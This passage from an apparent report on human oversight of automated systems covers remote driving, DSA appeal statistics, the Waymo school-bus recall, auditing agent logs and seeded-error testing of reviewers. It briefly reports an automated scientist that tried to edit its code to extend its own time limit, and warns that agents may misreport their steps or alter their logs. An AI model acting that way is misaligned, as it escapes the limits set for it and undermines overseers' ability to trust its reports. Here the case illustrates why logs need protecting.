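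Software can compensate for some of this. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) tested an aid on a small vehicle. Without the aid's steering component, at a delay of 500 milliseconds and a speed of only 1.2 metres per second, the inner wheel ended up an average of 15 centimetres over the lane border on a banked road. The average comes from three trials, which are enough to demonstrate the danger but too few to estimate its size reliably.

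### When the connection fails

A remote driver who loses the connection loses all control at once, so the vehicle needs a way to reach safety on its own. Motional's letter to Markey describes the usual method for remote assistance, in which the car moves to or stays in a safe position and comes to a controlled stop. May Mobility also has controls to prevent its cars from carrying out expired commands. Without them, a delayed instruction could move a car forward after a pedestrian has stepped in front of it.

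This fallback is harder to provide for a remotely driven car, since a person may be driving because the software could not handle the situation. Such a car may only be able to stop where it is, which is usually acceptable in an alley at 1 mph but could cause a collision on a fast road.

Germany has had national rules for remote driving since 1 December 2025. Before then, companies needed individual exemptions, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). *Germany*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, says that the connection must have low latency and few errors, and that the vehicle must automatically enter a minimal-risk state if the connection breaks. *Teleoperation Takes the Wheel*, published by Soliton Systems, which sells remote-driving equipment, puts the limit for video delay at 200 milliseconds. At 35 mph, a car travels 3.1 metres in that time.

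The vehicle's keeper must also employ the remote driver. This rule prevents private owners from hiring an outside service to drive them home, but it makes clear which organisation has to train and supervise the driver. US companies face no comparable federal standard for remote assistance, and Markey's office concluded that each has in effect set its own limit on delay.

### Oversight or simply doing the job

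The German rules also cover journeys in which there is no AI to oversee. *Remote Driving*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), distinguishes continuous remote driving, where the operator drives all the time, from an event-based kind. According to Heise's *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads*, a Berlin car-sharing service will be able to deliver rental cars to customers' doors. A person who drives such a car the whole way is its driver, even though they sit in an office.

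Event-based driving can include oversight, but mostly in the decision to take over. Someone who sees a robotaxi about to enter a flooded street and takes control has judged the system's plan and rejected it. Someone who takes control after an automated request to move the car steers in the same way, but is doing a job that the car could not do.

While a person drives remotely, someone or something should check the driver. SAE's definition lets the remote driver overrule the automated system, which is necessary if the system has wrongly refused to move. But a car that can detect an obstacle should at least slow down and make the operator confirm before the car touches it. Waymo limits a similar recovery tool more tightly than Tesla does. According to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*, specially trained staff can make a stuck Waymo car creep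 forward at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles, and Waymo says it has never used the tool outside training.

### Taking over an agent's browser or terminal

Users of AI agents can take control in much the same way. The MacStories reviewer who solved a CAPTCHA in ChatGPT Work's remote browser was doing a job for the agent, as a remote driver does for a stuck car. But a user who takes over because the agent has addressed an email to the wrong person is overseeing it. Delay is rarely dangerous in either case, since a web page usually stays as it is until the next click.

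A user who takes over from an agent may have difficulty knowing what it has already done. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database and deletes each old record once it has copied it. After 6,000 records, the user takes over the terminal, the text window in which the agent runs its commands. The last few lines on the screen don't show the deletions. If the user empties the new database to start again, those 6,000 records are lost, even though the user had complete control.

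When a user takes over from an agent, the agent should first pause and briefly report what it has changed, what is still running and what it was about to do. The agent needs similar information when it gets control back. Otherwise it may work from an old copy of a file and overwrite the user's correction.

A content moderator who decides whether to remove a post without a classifier's verdict has the same direct control. The post doesn't change while the moderator reads it, and they can look up an unfamiliar phrase before deciding. But they may not see the surrounding conversation, which can show that an apparent threat is a joke between friends.

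### One case at a time

Direct control takes a person's full attention for as long as it lasts. Moderators who decide 800 posts per shift, as in an earlier example, would need 1,250 shifts to decide a million. Remote driving is affordable for a large fleet only if the cars rarely need it.

Average demand is a poor guide to how many remote drivers a robotaxi service needs. In a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, each car needs a three-minute takeover once every 50 hours, so on average only three remote drivers would be busy at any moment. Even with ten on duty, if a power cut disabled the traffic lights and stranded 300 cars at once, the drivers would need 90 minutes to move them all.

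A takeover can influence later cases if the organisation learns from it. Motional trains its cars on routes that its remote staff have reviewed. It reports that the share of remote interactions involving unusual fixed obstacles has fallen from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% now, which it attributes to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. Because this is a share rather than a count, it doesn't show whether the cars need less help overall.

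Somebody also has to decide when a person should take over. In Tesla's first two remote-control crashes, a safety monitor in the car had asked for support. Tesla began removing these monitors in January 2026, so a request now has to come from the software, a passenger or someone watching from elsewhere. A stuck car is easy to recognise, but if the software makes a mistake with high confidence, the car keeps driving until somebody notices.

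## Checking decisions after they are made

A system that is confidently wrong doesn't flag its decision for human review, so the first person to notice the mistake is often someone who checks the decision after it has taken effect. In the chain q × d × a, a post-hoc audit can prevent only the harm that hasn't happened yet, which may be most of the harm from a suspended account but none of the harm from a crash. An audit can also lead to changes in how the system handles later cases, which may do more good than correcting cases one at a time.

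### Samples, complaints and incidents

Auditors get their cases in three main ways. They can draw a *random sample*, which gives them a representative view of the system's ordinary work. They can review a case after a *complaint*. Or they can conduct an *incident investigation*, which starts from a harm or a near miss and works back to the cause.

| Check | What it can do for this decision | What it can do for later decisions |
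|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Corrects the few errors that happen to be in the sample | Shows how common errors are, so that someone can fix the system |
| Complaint | Reverses the decision, if its effects are reversible | Little, unless someone looks for patterns across complaints |
| Incident investigation | Usually nothing, because the harm is done | Can find the cause and remove it |

Any of these checks can also find an error without undoing the harm or preventing a repeat. Suppose a social network wrongly removes a post announcing a demonstration on Saturday, and a moderator restores it on Monday after a complaint. By then the post is useless. If nobody asks why the filter removed it, the filter will probably remove the next announcement too.

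### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

Most of the evidence about later checks comes from content moderation in the European Union. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that restricts a post or an account must give the user a statement of reasons. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up.

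The platform has to reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint shows that the post was neither illegal nor against its terms, according to the legal text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. It must give reasons for its answer and tell the user about out-of-court appeals. Qualified staff must supervise these answers, and the platform may not decide complaints solely by automated means.

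This last rule applies to the complaint and not to the original decision. A platform may remove a post by software alone, and no person has to look at it unless somebody objects. The rule also doesn't say how long a person must spend on a complaint, or whether they may see the software's verdict first. (What regulators accept as human review is a separate question.)

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that by February 2026 users had contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems. The platforms reversed about 30% of them, which changed the outcome for almost 50 million posts, accounts and other items. This is strong evidence that later checks change decisions, but weaker evidence that they improve them, because the Commission does not report how many of the reversals were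 correct.

### Appeals outside the platform

A user who loses can take the dispute to an independent body certified under the DSA. One of these is Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. It asks the platform for the content, judges whether the decision followed the platform's own rules, and sends both sides its conclusion. From April 2025 to March 2026, it made more than 10,200 decisions, taking 65 days on average, according to its *Transparency Report*.

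| Type of dispute | Share of platform decisions overturned, where the Centre reviewed the content |
|---|---|
| All types | 59% |
| Posts left up after a report of hate speech | 70% |
| Posts removed as hate speech | 45% |
| Account suspensions | 35% |

The 70% figure comes from more than 1,400 reviewed posts, but the 45% figure comes from only 77. More than 1,000 of the disputes the Centre reviewed over posts left up came from three civil society organisations that focus on hate speech. These organisations look for posts that break the rules, and the Centre agreed with them 68% of the time, so the 70% figure does not show that platforms get most hate-speech reports wrong.

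The Centre had no content to review in 72% of its decisions. If a platform doesn't send the material within 30 days, the Centre may rule for the user by default. The problem was worst for account suspensions, where the Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes but got the relevant content in fewer than 150. Sometimes the platform said it could not find the content or sent only the short description on the user's profile. The user wins a default decision without anyone outside the platform having checked whether the suspension was right.

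Default decisions can also distort the statistics. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, calculates from the platforms' own reports that 85.5% of out-of-court decisions in the second half of 2025 went against the platform. If Appeals Centre Europe counted its default decisions as reversals, its reversal rate would rise from 59% to 88%, so the 85.5% figure may largely reflect missing files rather than poor moderation.

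Platforms don't have to follow the Centre's decisions, even those based on the content. In December 2025 a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude that had been blurred to comply with Meta's rules. The Centre sided with the photographer, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. But the Centre knew of only a handful of the three organisations' cases in which a platform had carried out its decision, so most of the posts it judged to be violations stayed online.

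### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA offers to an error rate that platforms assign themselves. But people don't complain at random. Those who know their post broke the rules often don't complain, while those who have lost an account they need for work have a strong reason to. Others don't complain because they don't know they can or because they expect to lose.

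Let e be the share of all decisions that are wrong, s the share of wrong decisions that people contest, and t the share of correct decisions that people contest. If reviewers judge every complaint correctly, then

**reversal rate = (e × s) / (e × s + (1 − e) × t)**

The reversal rate therefore depends on who complains as much as on how often the platform errs. **The numbers below are invented.**

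| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong removals | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong removals that users contest | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Correct removals that users contest | 9,800 | 9,000 |
| Reversal rate | 29% | 31% |
| Error rate | 2% | 10% |

Platform B makes five times as many mistakes as Platform A, but their reversal rates are almost the same because B's users contest only 4% of wrong removals, compared with 20% at A. If B made its complaint form easier to find, its reversal rate could go up or down without any change in how well it moderates.

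Reported reversal rates vary too much to be used to rank companies. In the reports Maynard tabulates, YouTube reversed its original decision in 9.6% of the complaints it decided, and the online shop SHEIN did so in 93.5%. YouTube also reported about 1.5 million suspensions for filing manifestly unfounded complaints. Weak complaints may therefore explain part of its low rate, but a reviewer who rejects too many good complaints would also produce a low rate.

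Contested decisions are also a small part of the total. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, analysed 439 million statements of reasons that eight large platforms issued in four months, and found that the platforms had automated the vast majority of the decisions behind them. At that rate, the eight platforms would make about 2.6 billion decisions in two years. The Commission's 165 million contested decisions would be about 6% of that total, and the reversed ones about 2%. These percentages are rough because the two sources cover different platforms and periods, and they don't show the error rate among the other 94%.

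Meta reports that about 91% of its enforcement actions on Facebook are correct, while Appeals Centre Europe overturns 55% of the Facebook removals it reviews. Both figures may be accurate, because the Centre reviews only decisions that someone has contested. To test Meta's figure, an outsider would need a random sample of all its decisions, including those nobody contested.

### What a clean sample proves

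A random sample of decisions can support a claim about all of them, and a larger sample supports a stronger claim. If an auditor checks n random cases and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n.

To derive the rule, let p be the true error rate. The chance that one random case is correct is 1 − p, and the chance that all n are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. So if the true rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of finding no errors in n cases would be less than 5%.

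Checking a random sample of decisions can detect common errors with little work. Suppose a social network wants to know whether more than 1% of its post removals are mistakes. An auditor who checks 300 random removals and finds no mistakes can be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than that. At five minutes per post, the work takes 25 hours. If the true rate were 2%, the sample would contain about six mistakes on average, and the chance of its containing none would be about one in 430.

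Now suppose the network's filter leaves up one credible murder threat in every 100,000 posts. A random sample of 300 posts would contain no such threat 99.7% of the time. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the auditor would need to check 300,000 posts and find no such threat, which would take about 12 years of full-time work. A company could therefore truthfully report that its monthly audit had found no missed threats even though its filter had left up hundreds.

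The bound is weaker if the auditor misses some errors. An auditor who recognises only a share d of errors can claim only that the error rate is below 3/(n × d). If d is one half, finding no errors in 300 cases supports a bound of 2% instead of 1%. The research on rare targets suggests that auditors will miss the largest share of errors when errors are rare, which is when they most need to catch them.

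Rare, severe errors therefore need a *targeted sample*, drawn from the cases where such errors are most likely or would do most damage. If all the missed threats are among the 0.1% of posts that mention both a weapon and a named person, one in 100 of those posts is a missed threat, and an auditor who reads 300 of them should find about three. For an AI agent, the sample could target irreversible actions. Anthropic estimates that these make up 0.8% of actions, or about 80 in every 10,000. An auditor could read all 80 in less time than a random sample of 300 actions, which would contain only two or three irreversible ones.

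A targeted sample finds only the kinds of error that its designer thought of. This one would miss a threat that uses slang for the weapon. Its error rate also can't be taken as the rate across all posts, so an organisation needs a random sample as well.

### The Waymo recall

The school district in Austin, Texas, found a rare error by checking what was in effect a targeted sample. In September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus as children were getting off. After hearing about this, the Austin district reviewed video from the cameras on its own buses, which record vehicles that fail to stop. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district's bus drivers had reported nothing, but the video showed Waymo cars illegally passing its buses 20 times since August.

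Checking a random sample of driving would have been impractical. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened the US regulator's investigation. Waymo later identified 12 citations, issued over about seven weeks, that it traced to the same software fault. If those were the only violations, there was one about every 1.2 million miles. An auditor would have needed about 3.6 million miles without a violation to show that the rate was lower than that. At an average of 20 mph, that is 180,000 hours of video.

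NHTSA opened its investigation based on a single media report. It reasoned that with so many miles driven, similar incidents had probably already happened. The agency sensibly treated the incident as evidence that a type of error exists, not as a measure of how often the error occurs.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed by Waymo, explains the cause. The software had a feature to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that release, some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they might be in its way, and drove on while its lights were still flashing.

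| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First known violation from this cause, which Waymo found through its own monitoring |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix outside its normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Further violations in Austin |
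| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

The fix reached every car eight weeks after the first known violation. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault. No later check could undo the violations, so the investigation could protect only children who boarded a bus afterwards.

It may not have protected all of them. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA said when it opened its query into 2,895 vehicles that most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo reported the fix complete.

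That doesn't mean the fix made things worse, because the period after it was much longer and people were by then looking for violations. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA has kept the total confidential. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a rate for either period. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but a citation requires somebody to notice the violation, and the bus drivers in Austin had reported none of the violations the cameras recorded.

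One likely explanation for the later violations is that cars can pass a school bus for more than one reason. A fix to the software's priorities would not have prevented the violation on 12 January, which followed a remote worker's wrong answer. An investigation may find one real cause and leave others in place, so somebody has to keep counting violations after the repair. In December, Waymo went back and collected data on the district's buses, apparently to help its cars recognise their signals (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

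Meanwhile, the cars kept driving at school hours. The district had asked Waymo to stop for four hours each morning and afternoon until it had solved the problem, but Waymo declined because it disagreed about the risk. In an email to the company, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked whether it had stopped or planned to, but did not order it to stop. Waymo was more cautious in a later recall, over cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways, and restricted freeway driving while it developed the remedy, according to NHTSA. An organisation that finds a serious fault before it has a repair can often protect people by limiting where or when the system runs.

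### Reconstructing an agent's work

An AI agent usually leaves a more detailed record than a moderation filter, because the program around the model can log every command and reply. An auditor can in principle follow the whole job, but the record can be far longer than the result. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. To produce the two names, the agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words.

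Reading that log at an ordinary pace takes about half an hour. If a company's agents did 1,000 such jobs a day, an auditor would need 150 hours to read a random sample of 300. The auditor might still not understand what happened, because the log may show that an agent chose a tool or dropped a constraint but not why, and other parts of the record may be in separate files.

An auditor who knows how a task should be done can search for the expected steps instead of reading everything. In the fruit fly laboratory, where an agent used a single fly to represent the whole group, a correct run would have produced an average speed for each fly. An auditor who looks for those averages will soon notice that they are missing.

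The error that shifts every label by one video frame needs a different check, because the log shows no failure or missing step. An auditor could catch it by picking a moment when a fly's foot visibly touches the ground and checking whether the label changes at that frame.

Passi and Singh advise against auditing an agent by asking it to explain itself, because a model's account of its own steps can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. An auditor should check any such explanation against the recorded commands and files. To make this easier, Passi and Singh suggest that builders let users click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it.

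The agent must also be unable to alter the record. Passi and Singh describe how the company Sakana AI tested an automated scientist whose experiments had a time limit. When the experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making them faster. An agent that can rewrite its own limits might also be able to rewrite its log, so the organisation should store logs where the agent has no permission to change them.

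When an audit finds a faulty result, the laboratory can discard it and rerun the analysis because it still has the raw data, but a company whose agent has already sent faulty figures to customers can only issue a correction.

### Who has to act on a finding

An expert, careful auditor may reach the right conclusions and still change nothing. In the terms used earlier, this auditor has epistemic access without causal power. An auditor's causal power depends on what other people are required to do with the findings.

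The DSA obliges a platform to reverse a wrong decision when a complaint exposes it, but that duty alone does not change the filter. The platform may use the result to improve its models, as Meta has done with past appeal decisions, or it may only restore the post, in which case the same mistake can happen again. Decisions by out-of-court bodies oblige it to do even less, though patterns in them can still matter. The Slovak group digiQ sent Appeals Centre Europe disputes over hate speech in Slovak, much of which the platforms' filters had missed or never checked. The Centre found violations in 84% of the posts it reviewed. It passed examples to the European Commission for a report on systemic risks, which could lead to pressure to improve moderation of Slovak as a whole.

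NHTSA has stronger powers. If it concludes that Waymo's fix was inadequate, it can press for a new or wider recall. Its first investigation led to changes across a whole fleet, which a complaint about one car could not have achieved.

A company that buys an AI agent has to create such obligations for itself. Passi and Singh recommend that it adopt the product only if it gets access to logs and the right to an independent assessment, since otherwise it would depend on the vendor's goodwill after a failure. It should also decide in advance what counts as an incident and who may halt the agent, withdraw its passwords or demand that it redo the work. Passi and Singh would count a result reached by the wrong method as an incident even if nobody has been harmed yet.

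A post-hoc audit is oversight when the errors it finds can be undone and someone is required to change the system in response. Without that requirement, auditors can keep correcting individual cases while the system makes new errors. If the harm is permanent, even an audit that requires changes comes too late for the first people affected.

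## Testing whether a given arrangement works

Before anyone is harmed, an organisation can find out whether a human role works, but only by testing it deliberately. Public confidence is a poor guide to whether the role works. According to In-Mind's article on oversight, people adopt AI systems more readily when a human is involved, and even a human whose role is purely symbolic can make a system feel more familiar.

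The test has four steps:

1. List the harmful outcomes that the person is supposed to prevent.
2. Trace which of them reach the person in time.
3. Measure how many of those the person stops, and how many harmless cases the person stops by mistake.
4. Compare the outcomes with the person and without.

The order saves work, because there is no point in measuring how carefully someone reads if the harmful cases never reach them.

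### Listing the harms and tracing them

Suppose an AI agent pays a company's suppliers, and an accountant has to approve every payment above €1,000. For each harm on its list, the company follows a past or invented case through the system. It notes when the case reaches the accountant, what the screen shows and what the accountant can still do.

| Harm | Does it reach the accountant in time? |
|---|---|
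| A €20,000 payment to a fake supplier | Yes |
| A €20,000 payment to a real supplier whose bank details a fraudster has changed | Yes, but the screen shows only the supplier's name |
| Fifty duplicate payments of €400 | No, each is below the limit |
| An email that sends the supplier list to a stranger | No, the agent sends emails without approval |

Even a perfect accountant could reliably prevent only the first of these harms. The company has learned this in an afternoon, without testing anybody.

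Gaube and colleagues offer a template for describing such an arrangement, including the signals the overseers receive, how they decide and how they can intervene. When they applied it to a hiring system, they found two official overseers, each of whom might leave the work to the other.

### Why approval rates mislead

The easiest figure to collect is the share of requests that the reviewer approves, but it says almost nothing about the catch rate. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, even a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts, and reviewers who catch almost nothing can match that figure. The table assumes 10,000 prompts, 10 of them dangerous:

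| Reviewer | Approval rate | Dangerous prompts stopped, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops every dangerous prompt and nothing else | 99.9% | 10 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 |
| Refuses 10 prompts at random | 99.9% | 0.01 on average |
| Refuses 100 prompts, including 8 dangerous ones | 99% | 8 |
| Refuses 100 prompts at random | 99% | 0.1 on average |

Override rates have the same flaw, as the refund clerk's many mistaken blocks showed. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, recommends logging each override with the reason for it. A second person can then check how many overrides were right, but the log leaves out every dangerous prompt the reviewer approved.

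Measuring the catch rate on real cases is also slow. The organisation would need about 100,000 prompts to get 100 dangerous ones, and somebody would then have to find those the reviewer missed.

### Seeded errors

Seeding errors is quicker, because the organisation already knows which cases are wrong and only has to count how many the reviewer catches. Airports have done this for decades with a method called *threat image projection*. The X-ray system occasionally adds a pre-recorded picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspicious item, the system immediately reveals whether it was a test. After a test, the screener inspects the bag again without the added picture.

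*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests from 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. To find out whether the scores reflected skill at finding real threats, the researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which recruits tried to carry prohibited items through security in their baggage. Screeners found 79% of those items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

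So the projected images separate stronger screeners from weaker ones. But screeners found a larger share of projected items than of real ones, so someone who catches 90% of seeded errors will probably catch fewer than 90% of real ones.

Seeding can also make reviewers better. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with feedback to the 250 ordinary ones helped the students find more of the Ts, with hardly any more false alarms. In another experiment, people searched for either a T or an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the added trials.

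An organisation should plant test examples of every kind of harm on its list, because practice with one kind may not help reviewers catch another. An accountant who regularly sees fake suppliers in the tests, for example, may get no better at noticing changed bank details. The organisation should also keep planting examples after the test. It measured the catch rate while the reviewer was seeing errors more often than usual, and that rate may not hold if the planted errors stop.

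### Twenty cases or a thousand

A small test gives a very uncertain result. The margin of error is roughly

**2 × √(d × (1 − d) / n)**

where d is the catch rate and n is the number of seeded errors. The table shows the range of true catch rates that would fit a reviewer who caught 80% of them, at the usual 95% confidence level. (It uses a slightly different formula that works better for small samples.)

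| Seeded errors | Caught | Plausible true catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77% to 82% |

With 20 cases, the company can't tell a reviewer who misses two errors in five from one who misses one in twelve. Even a reviewer who catches all 20 could still have a true catch rate of 86%. But 20 cases are enough to identify a very poor reviewer, since one who catches only two of them almost certainly misses most errors.

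At the airport, about 2.9% of bags contained a projected item. If the accountant approves 400 payments a month, reviewing 1,000 seeded errors at that rate would take about seven years. A company with few cases can pool the results of several reviewers, or run a separate exercise with many errors. But reviewers will probably catch a larger share of the errors in the exercise than they do at work, because errors are more common in the exercise.

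Pooled results describe the team and can't be used to judge one member. Buser and colleagues calculated how many tests each screener needed before differences in their scores mostly reflected differences in skill. About 100 were enough for a rough comparison while the tests were reasonably hard. For decisions that affect a screener's job, they recommend a stricter standard, which required 214 tests on average. The number of tests needed rose over the four years as average scores approached 90%, because easy tests barely separate good screeners from very good ones.

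### When reviewers recognise the tests

A seeded error measures attention to real errors only if it looks like a real error. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 professional screeners rate 600 projected images. About a third showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, so a screener could score well by learning to spot bad editing. These problems affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray, but 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

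The equivalent for an AI agent would be a seeded payment request with a supplier name nobody has seen before and a suspiciously round amount. It is safer to take an error the agent really made and change the details.

Reviewers also become familiar with the tests. The European airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, yet scores kept rising, and Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity. *Covert Testing*, a page from the US Transportation Security Administration, describes officers learning to discover the testers' methods, after which the testers start again with harder ones. Screeners who encounter threats only as tests may also assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no test image.

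Testing people at work also raises ethical problems. A seeded error must never take effect, so a false scan must stay out of the patient's record and an approved test payment must not move money. In content moderation, seeding means showing reviewers more violent or abusive material. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that an employer may reuse the data to judge their performance. A fair employer would tell reviewers that some cases are tests, but not which ones, and explain what happens to the results.

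Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. This is risky if the score counts only missed threats, because a reviewer can then protect themselves by refusing more of everything.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use signal detection theory to distinguish two qualities of people who check AI outputs. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can detect errors. *Response bias* is their tendency to report an error, given the evidence they perceive. Two reviewers with different response biases may be equally suspicious of a payment, but one refuses it and the other approves it.

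To calculate both, a tester needs the share of errors that the reviewer stops (h) and the share of harmless cases that they stop by mistake (f). In the standard model:

**sensitivity = z(h) − z(f)**

**response bias = −½ × (z(h) + z(f))**

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(95%) is about 1.64. A sensitivity of zero means the reviewer stops harmful and harmless cases at the same rate. A positive bias means the reviewer is reluctant to refuse. The three reviewers below are invented.

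| Reviewer | Errors stopped | Harmless cases stopped | Sensitivity | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 95% | 50% | 1.64 | −0.82 |
| Trusting | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Skilled | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |

The suspicious reviewer has the highest catch rate of the three but is no better than the trusting reviewer at telling errors from harmless cases. If 10 of 10,000 prompts were dangerous, the suspicious reviewer would wrongly refuse about 5,000 harmless ones, and the skilled reviewer about 500.

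A reviewer with low sensitivity needs better information, more time or more training, while one with a strong bias needs different instructions or incentives. Threatening the trusting reviewer with dismissal might make them as suspicious as the other reviewer without improving their judgement.

The same calculation helps to judge a new design. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people stopped more harmful requests with the prompt organised around the consequence than with the most basic one, but they also refused more legitimate requests. By these formulas, sensitivity rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, so the prompt made people better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones. It also made them less reluctant to refuse.

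Even airports usually measure only how many threats screeners catch, not how often they raise false alarms. Buser and colleagues had no usable figures on false alarms because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons, such as large bottles of liquid. An organisation that plants errors to test its reviewers should therefore also plant harmless cases that look slightly odd, and count how many the reviewers refuse. If the errors are unfair decisions, the organisation must first choose a standard of fairness so that it can tell which cases are errors.

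### What the person adds to the software

The last step is to work out what would happen without the person. If software already checks the same cases, the person contributes only by catching errors that the software misses. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers includes enough figures to calculate this.

| | Tester approved the command | Tester stopped the command |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier allowed it** | 110 | 6 |
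| **Classifier blocked it** | 800 | 137 |

The classifier alone stopped 937 dangerous commands (89.0%). Adding the testers would raise this to 943 (89.6%). The testers' own catch rate of 13.6% overstates how much they add, because the classifier also stopped 137 of the 143 commands they caught.

The testers stopped only 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, so a second check adds much less than one would expect from the two catch rates alone.

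The result also depends on whose decision is final. The total of 943 applies if either the tester or the classifier can block a command. If the tester could overrule the classifier and answered as in the study, the two together would stop only 143.

These figures are based on answers from people who worked without the classifier. People who knew the classifier had already checked a command might pay even less attention, or they might pay more if it left them with far fewer prompts. To find out, someone would have to test people working with the classifier.

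The company with the accountant could let a random half of its small, recoverable payments skip review for a few months and compare the losses between the two halves. That would be reckless for large payments, so for those the company can record what the agent proposed and what the accountant decided. A second accountant, not told whose decision was whose, can then judge the cases where they differed, since those are the only ones where the first accountant changed the outcome.

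A person who knows more than the software does not necessarily improve the outcome. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) argues that an audit should ask whether the person's information would change the action that matters. An accountant may know that a supplier has a new director, but if the payment is correct either way, knowing this does not prevent a loss.

### When people improve on an AI

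Experiments on people working with AI suggest what this comparison might show. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better.

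Much depended on who was better at the task. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate this:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

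In nearly all the experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

That analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI, but the pattern has persisted. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find 420 papers on generative AI and combine their results. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on the small share of results that also measured the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this may reflect other features of those experiments.

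People still catch errors that AI makes, but it is hard to know which items to give them. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared people and AI on 3,957 items from safety-related tasks. On 12.7% of the items, groups of people working without AI help were right and the AI was wrong. Dividing the items perfectly between the two would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%, but none of the methods the researchers tested consistently improved accuracy. People with AI assistance corrected fewer of the AI's errors than people working without it.

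In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) sent people the items on which the AI was least confident. But the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and the gain over the AI alone was only 0.4 percentage points.

Most of these studies measure average performance, but oversight often exists to prevent a few very serious errors. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they reliably stop a payment that would bankrupt the company. An organisation that relies on this argument should insert test payments of that kind and check that the reviewer stops them.

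### Signs that review is weakening

A test describes the reviewers as they were that month. Between tests, the organisation can watch for changes in how they work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes several measures:

- Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.
- Review time does not rise as the agent's actions become more complex.
- Reviewers disagree with the agent less and less often.
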